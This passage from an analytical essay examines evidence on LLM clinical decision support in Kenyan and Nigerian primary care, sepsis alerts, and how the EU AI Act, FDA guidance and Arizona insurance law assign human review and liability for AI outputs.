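In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For every 1,000 visits in the main study period, the reported reductions work out roughly like this:

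| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 278 | 190 | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 349 | 313 | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 345 | 290 | 16% |
| Treatment | 566 | 494 | 13% |

By this standard, about half of the patients whose clinicians had the AI still received flawed treatment. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error, so the standard was somewhat subjective. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

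A bigger concern is that the physicians judged the records without seeing the patients. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller notes. If two clinicians both ask about allergies but only the one with the AI writes down the answer, the other appears to have made an error. By the end of the study, the typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. Treatment errors were 22% lower with the tool when GPT-4.1 rated the records, and 13% lower when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could arise because an LLM was grading notes written with an LLM checking them.

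Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in a good result. Penda developed the tool, and OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Random assignment and blinded rating limited how much these interests could affect the figures, but the finding still needed an independent test.

### Getting clinicians to respond

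At first, clinicians with AI Consult did little about its warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check of some part of the visit was still red. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, and at the start 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red.

Penda's engineers made the tool faster because its responses had been reaching clinicians too late. Managers and respected colleagues then coached the staff and persuaded those who wrote their notes after the visit to write them during it. Clinicians also received their own left-in-red rates and their rankings among their peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

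The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% after the coaching began. The margins of error overlap, so part of that difference may be chance. The software had also improved in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much the coaching helped.

Responding to the AI took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those speeds, a clinician working eight hours without a break would see about 29 patients instead of 37.

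Ranking clinicians by the AI's signals is also risky, because they can learn to satisfy the software without treating patients any better. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. They may be right, but the clinicians could also have been learning to write notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag. Its signals were informative but unreliable. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment signal was red, and in 34% where it was green.

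### The randomised trial

A more independent test followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347, leaving out the rest mainly because they couldn't reach them afterwards or because more than one officer had treated them.

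The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing whether a patient's officer had used the AI.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
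|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. Adjustment can reverse the result because the two groups' patients weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treated them, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI.

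The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel did rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes higher with AI Consult. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. If half of the ordinary notes met a given standard, about 63% of the notes written with the AI would meet it. But the tool didn't significantly improve the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the care of patients with high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

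Running the LLM cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### What a 14-day trial can miss

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that only offers advice. Their best estimate of the effect is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is correct, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result, using the planners' allowance for similarities among patients of the same officer. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about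 139,000 patients. Recruiting them at the trial's pace would take more than three years, and the model would be obsolete long before recruitment ended.

AI Consult may also have influenced the control group, which would make a difference between the groups harder to detect. The trial started four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably already used AI Consult and may have kept habits they learned from it. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they learned.

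Another explanation is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says that even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes very little when many illnesses clear up on their own. If AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as in the 2025 study, and one such error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent only one or two failures per 1,000 patients. This trial would almost certainly not detect that difference.

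Some benefits would also appear too late to be measured. If Njeri had sent the boy home with an undiagnosed heart defect, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

Patients' behaviour can make good care look bad. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one may look for it elsewhere. If they also return to Penda more often, a tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could increase the number of recorded treatment failures.

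### Warnings that clinicians don't follow

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red signals and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Nobody offered the officers extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial may have measured a weaker version of the arrangement than Penda achieved with coaching.

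This is a plausible explanation for the small effect, but the panel had only the written record, and an officer may have had a good reason that she didn't write down. Njeri told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time, although it is seldom wrong.

During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings, because red signals weren't reliably visible in the first weeks. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version of the tool had produced several red signals. About 40% of visits in that group ended with a red signal, so finding one after a death is weak evidence that showing it to the clinician would have saved the patient.

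Hospitals have faced this problem for longer, and the best-known example is TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins that asks a clinician to evaluate each warning. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a 2022 study of TREWS in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, in which adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger reduction of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk. It also reports that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI.

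This comparison doesn't establish that responding to the alert saved lives, because the study didn't randomise how quickly clinicians responded. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that staff may have been overstretched where alerts went unanswered. Suppose that 14% of patients with sepsis die on quiet wards and 20% on busy ones, and that a quick response makes no difference. If both kinds of ward have the same number of patients, and staff respond quickly to 80% of alerts on quiet wards and 20% on busy ones, mortality will be 15.2% after quick responses and 18.8% after slow ones. That gap is as large as the one in the study. The researchers adjusted for many differences between patients, but may not have accounted for how busy staff were.

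Design may affect whether staff respond to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It credits much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped to design it, but accepts that the two systems also differ in other ways. Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured results in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. If such alerts do save lives, hospitals also have to avoid retraining the model on records in which high-risk patients look low-risk because their treatment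 worked.

### Better notes or better care?

The last explanation for the Kenyan result is that experts who read a record may see improvements that don't matter to the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, for their working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving an LLM's comments. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 patients from the written notes alone.

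The health workers liked the feedback. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% they said that the LLM had helped them to provide better care. The physicians' ratings were less encouraging:

| Plans with at least one error, according to | Before the LLM's comments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians (59 patients) | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | 90% |
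| On-site physicians (450 patients) | 64% | 63% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. The team chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change after the comments, so these patients aren't typical. But both groups of physicians judged the same plans, and only those who hadn't met the patients saw a clear benefit.

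Laboratory tests showed little benefit either. The health workers had failed to order a test for 45 of 49 patients with anaemia, and after the LLM's comments that number fell to 44. The comments led to 27 more anaemia tests, which found one more case. For malaria, the comments helped the health workers drop 30 needless tests.

The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. The LLM made nearly four suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed. More complete notes might have helped the LLM a little. When the team gave it the physician's observations instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but much of its other advice would still have moved the plan further from the physician's.

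The study couldn't measure whether the LLM's feedback improved patients' health, because the physicians treated everyone and the feedback never affected the care. The health workers also knew that their plans wouldn't be carried out, and they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. The on-site physicians are also an imperfect standard, because they failed to order a test for 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, the same number as the health workers without the LLM.

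Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians seems to concern high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Researchers would have to follow such patients for years and count their strokes and heart attacks to find out who was right.

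## What the law asks of the reviewer and who is held responsible

The health workers in Kano could follow bad advice without consequences because a physician treated every patient. In routine care, lawmakers have to decide what a reviewer must do and who is responsible for the errors she misses. They can require a signature, which is easy to check but proves little. Requiring an actual judgement protects the patient, but it is much harder to prove that the reviewer made one.

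### What the EU asks of makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, divides oversight duties between the maker of a high-risk system and the hospital that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

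For the thyroid image reader, this means the maker must give the endocrinologist a way to reject a flag, and the hospital must train her and allow her to use it. The two articles cover three of the four conditions in the commentary that Duke Health described: knowledge, authority and a practical way to intervene. Neither mentions the fourth, the time a reviewer needs. A regulator could argue that "support" includes time, but a hospital that gives the endocrinologist 30 seconds per scan could dispute that.

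The Act requires makers and hospitals to create the conditions in which somebody could judge an output, but it doesn't require a signature or a judgement on every output. Hospitals must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. An inspector could use those logs to check whether oversight was only nominal if the maker designed the system to record when reviewers open and approve each output. Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

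### Which date applies to medical devices

The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues expected them to start that August, but in July the EU postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were running late.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
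| Stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The rules for high-risk AI apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that a device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as the vast majority do. The simplest devices, which their makers certify themselves, may fall outside the rules.

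Many devices won't have to comply even then. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market by that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that buys an image reader in July 2028 could use it for years without these protections. The exemption also gives the maker a reason to avoid a redesign, even if clinicians' corrections show that the product needs one.

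The amendment may also weaken the maker's duties. It requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply as well. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Hospitals could then still have to provide a competent reviewer, while the rules on designing a system the reviewer can oversee came from device law. This need not harm the reviewer, because the Commission must not lower the overall level of protection, but much depends on how it judges whether the two sets of rules are equivalent. A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise device law would further reduce the AI Act's role in medical devices.

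The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI. The duty already in force is now weaker, and organisations only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU wanted to spare small companies a burden, which is reasonable for a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. For hospitals, Article 26's stricter requirement for a competent reviewer will matter more, but it won't apply to most devices until 2028.

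### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the reviewer's role helps to determine whether the FDA examines the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
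- It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
- It lets her review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she needn't rely primarily on them.

The thyroid image reader fails the first criterion, no matter how easily the endocrinologist can check its output. Software that uses a patient's chart to suggest migraine drugs to a doctor could meet all four criteria.

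The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. For the doctor about to prescribe propranolol, a note that the software hadn't read the scanned letters would be far more useful than an account of its statistical methods.

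This test concerns the software's purpose and design, not what doctors do with it. Software could still qualify for the exemption if every doctor in a hospital approved its recommendations unread. Like the AI Act, the test requires only that the reviewer have an opportunity to judge the output. The difference is that software that passes can reach clinics with no FDA review, so the exemption relies on clinicians to check recommendations from software the agency hasn't checked.

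In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the criteria without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still oversee the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

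The FDA hasn't said where the line falls between those two cases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as "time critical". Lawyers also disagree about the change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software with a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger think such software is still a device and the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it. The wording of the guidance supports them, so the agency could reverse its policy without a new law.

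Limited evidence from Spitzer and colleagues suggests that a single recommendation is less dangerous than a list, so dropping the preference for lists may do little harm. Exempting risk scores is more worrying, because a score that hasn't been properly validated looks just as precise as one that has. Gonzalez and Newberger raise the same concern, even though they consider the FDA's past approach to low-risk software too cautious.

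In the new guidance, the FDA also asks makers for less detailed explanations, to avoid overloading the reader. That may help a busy doctor, provided the maker doesn't leave out the weakness she most needs to know about. The FDA also now treats automation bias as part of the fourth criterion. Cooley objects that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but the trials with planted errors are much better evidence for the concern.

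### A signature or a judgement on insurance denials

Arizona has tried several answers to this question for health insurers, whose doctors may sign off denials that software has proposed:

| | What the law required, or would have required |
|---|---|
| Earlier rule on refusing treatment in advance | The medical director who made the denial signs it, and the insurer explains it in writing |
| House version of a 2025 bill | A health professional reviews each case individually, and insurers may not use AI to deny care on medical grounds |
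| The bill as enacted, in force since July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgement |
| A separate law, in force since September 2025 | No signature on refusals in advance, but the insurer records which director was responsible |

According to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025), the earlier rule required a signature and an explanation. The Arizona Legislature's enacted *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the director to make a judgement when an insurer denies a claim, or refuses to authorise treatment in advance, because it considers the care medically unnecessary. The director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

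The House version contains the ban on AI, but the enacted law never mentions AI. This probably makes the law stronger. A ban would have encouraged insurers to argue about what counts as AI, and Cigna denies that its claims system, PxDx, is an algorithm. The enacted law applies whether the recommendation came from an LLM, a simple matching program or a nurse. It also lets insurers approve claims automatically, so doctors spend their time on the decisions that could deprive a patient of care.

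Approving 50 denials with a few clicks can hardly count as 50 individual reviews. But the act sets no minimum review time and no penalty, and it doesn't specify which records the director must open. The word "solely" also weakens it, because a director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at the diagnosis could claim to have relied on both. Real review would also be expensive. If an insurer denies 60,000 claims a month on medical grounds and each review takes five minutes, the work takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time doctors. An insurer that employs only three has probably not complied, and a regulator could work that out from the staffing and claim numbers without reading any files.

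Dropping the signature doesn't undermine all this, because a signature never showed that anybody had read the claim. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that insurers must still record the responsible director, and that the state can take action against those that don't. The name helps an investigator, who then needs to know what that person saw. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, argues that most insurers can prove somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can reproduce the data and rules as they stood at the time. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a company in the health insurance business, and gives no figures for this, but the point is sound because nobody can assess a judgement without knowing what information it was based on.

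### Who answers for the error

The House version of the Arizona bill would also have made it unprofessional conduct to issue a denial without individual review, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. Professional boards usually handle such conduct, so the penalty would presumably have fallen on the reviewer, although the insurer decides how many denials she must handle.

Liability for medical errors can fall on the clinician in the same way. Suppose the doctor sends the propranolol prescription and her patient has a severe asthma attack:

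| | What they could have changed | What the records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the software reads scanned letters, or warns that it hasn't | A draft with a label saying that a doctor must review it |
| Clinic | Whether staff enter old diagnoses in the chart, and how many messages each doctor gets | A policy that doctors check every draft |
| Doctor | Whether she opens the chart before sending | Her approval, with the time |

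The developer and the clinic had months to prevent the error and the doctor had perhaps a minute, but someone who reads only the last column will blame her. The label instructing her to review the draft also helps the developer argue that the decision was hers. How a court would divide the liability depends on the country and the facts, but the paperwork favours everyone except the doctor. A record of her screen could help her by showing that nothing on it suggested asthma.

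A reviewer who overrides the software may still be held responsible. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for what the law can reasonably demand of a professional. They use it to ask when an AI tool is so well validated, available and integrated into care that a doctor should be expected to consider its advice. After that point, ignoring a correct warning could count against the doctor, just as following a wrong one could.

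The concept can also work in her favour. If no reasonable doctor could open forty charts in an evening on top of her other work, it makes little sense to demand it of her, and the clinic that gave her the messages should answer for the result. Tambone and colleagues offer a way of thinking about such cases, but courts have not adopted it as a rule, and the answer will vary between countries.

Fines under the AI Act fall on the system's maker and on whoever deploys it, which will usually be the hospital and not the doctor it employs. However, a doctor with her own practice may be the deployer herself. A fine paid to the state doesn't compensate the patient or settle whether the doctor was negligent.

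### Price's case for relying less on clinicians

Price thinks the law places too much of a burden on individual clinicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, he writes that the idea of the physician's final responsibility poorly describes modern medicine. The Regulatory Review summarises his account of how clinicians end up with this burden. The FDA checks many products centrally but leaves clinicians to judge each recommendation. Hospitals are supposed to test products locally, but small or poor ones lack the staff, so they too leave the job to their clinicians.

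The reviewing clinician may be unable to see the flaws she is supposed to catch. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A clinician also can't compensate for gaps in the data that she hasn't been told about, and Price adds that fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

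For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewers clear, limited tasks, with training and continuing support. A doctor can check that a drug list is complete but can't be expected to make sure the AI is safe. In the long run, he wants regulators to test how some systems perform with minimal help from clinicians and approve those that are safe, so that clinics with little medical expertise can use them. Experts would then check random samples of the systems' work.

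The testing proposal is the strongest part of his argument, because a maker that has to show its product is safe without an expert can't count on a careful doctor to make up for its faults. The random checks are weaker protection. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none, and experts would need to check about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. For rare but deadly errors, regulators would also need reports of harm and hard limits.

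### The case for keeping an empowered clinician

AMIA agrees with Price that having a clinician check outputs isn't enough. It wants makers to disclose their training data and publish the equivalent of a drug label, listing when doctors should and shouldn't use the product. It also wants hospitals to share responsibility for the system's performance. But it insists that AI should support clinicians, not replace them, and that the need for human oversight grows with the potential harm. People, and not only a second AI, should review the system's explanations. Fully autonomous systems would face the strictest regulation.

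The American Medical Association also wants physicians to stay in the loop. According to Knight, its proposed framework for clinical AI makes a system's authority depend on evidence, defined conditions of use and clear accountability. A supporter of Price could accept all three requirements. The disagreement is over whether evidence could ever be good enough to justify leaving the clinician out.

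That matters most where there are few doctors. Imagine a district where health workers see 300 patients a day and the only doctor can check 96 care plans if she spends five minutes on each and does nothing else. Suppose that 20% of the health workers' own plans contain a harmful error, falling to 15% with AI advice and 8% if the doctor also checks the plan:

| Rule | Patients with a harmful error |
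|---|---|
| AI advice only where the doctor can check the plan | 48 |
| AI advice for everyone, with no checks by the doctor | 45 |
| AI advice for everyone, and the doctor checks as many plans as she can | 38 |

Strictly requiring a doctor's review gives the worst result here because it deprives 204 patients of useful advice. The best rule keeps the doctor's review but doesn't make every patient wait for it. The doctor could improve the result further by choosing the riskiest plans to review.

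But this result depends on the AI advice being useful. If the advice left the error rate at 20%, the third rule would do no better than the first, and if the advice raised the rate to 25%, the third rule would harm about ten more patients. The results from Kano and Kenya give little reason to assume a large benefit, though neither study tested an AI working alone.

In Price's pneumonia example, an algorithm fails when it moves between well-equipped hospitals. Such an algorithm could fail badly in a rural clinic, where nobody may have the expertise to notice. Regulators who want to approve a system for rural clinics should therefore require tests there, and compare it with the care patients currently get rather than with specialist care they can't access.

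AMIA's position can fit these settings if the expert doesn't have to be on site. A small regional team could decide which tools the clinics use, audit samples and switch off a faulty system, while health workers examine the patients. But AMIA also asks for people with the relevant expertise to stay engaged at every point of care. If that means a doctor has to take part in every decision, many clinics couldn't use the software.

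Approving a system to work without a clinician would also change who is liable, since there would be no doctor's approval on record when it harmed someone. AMIA wants policymakers to clarify liability for medical AI. For autonomous systems, they would have to decide before any patient is hurt whether the maker or the clinic pays.
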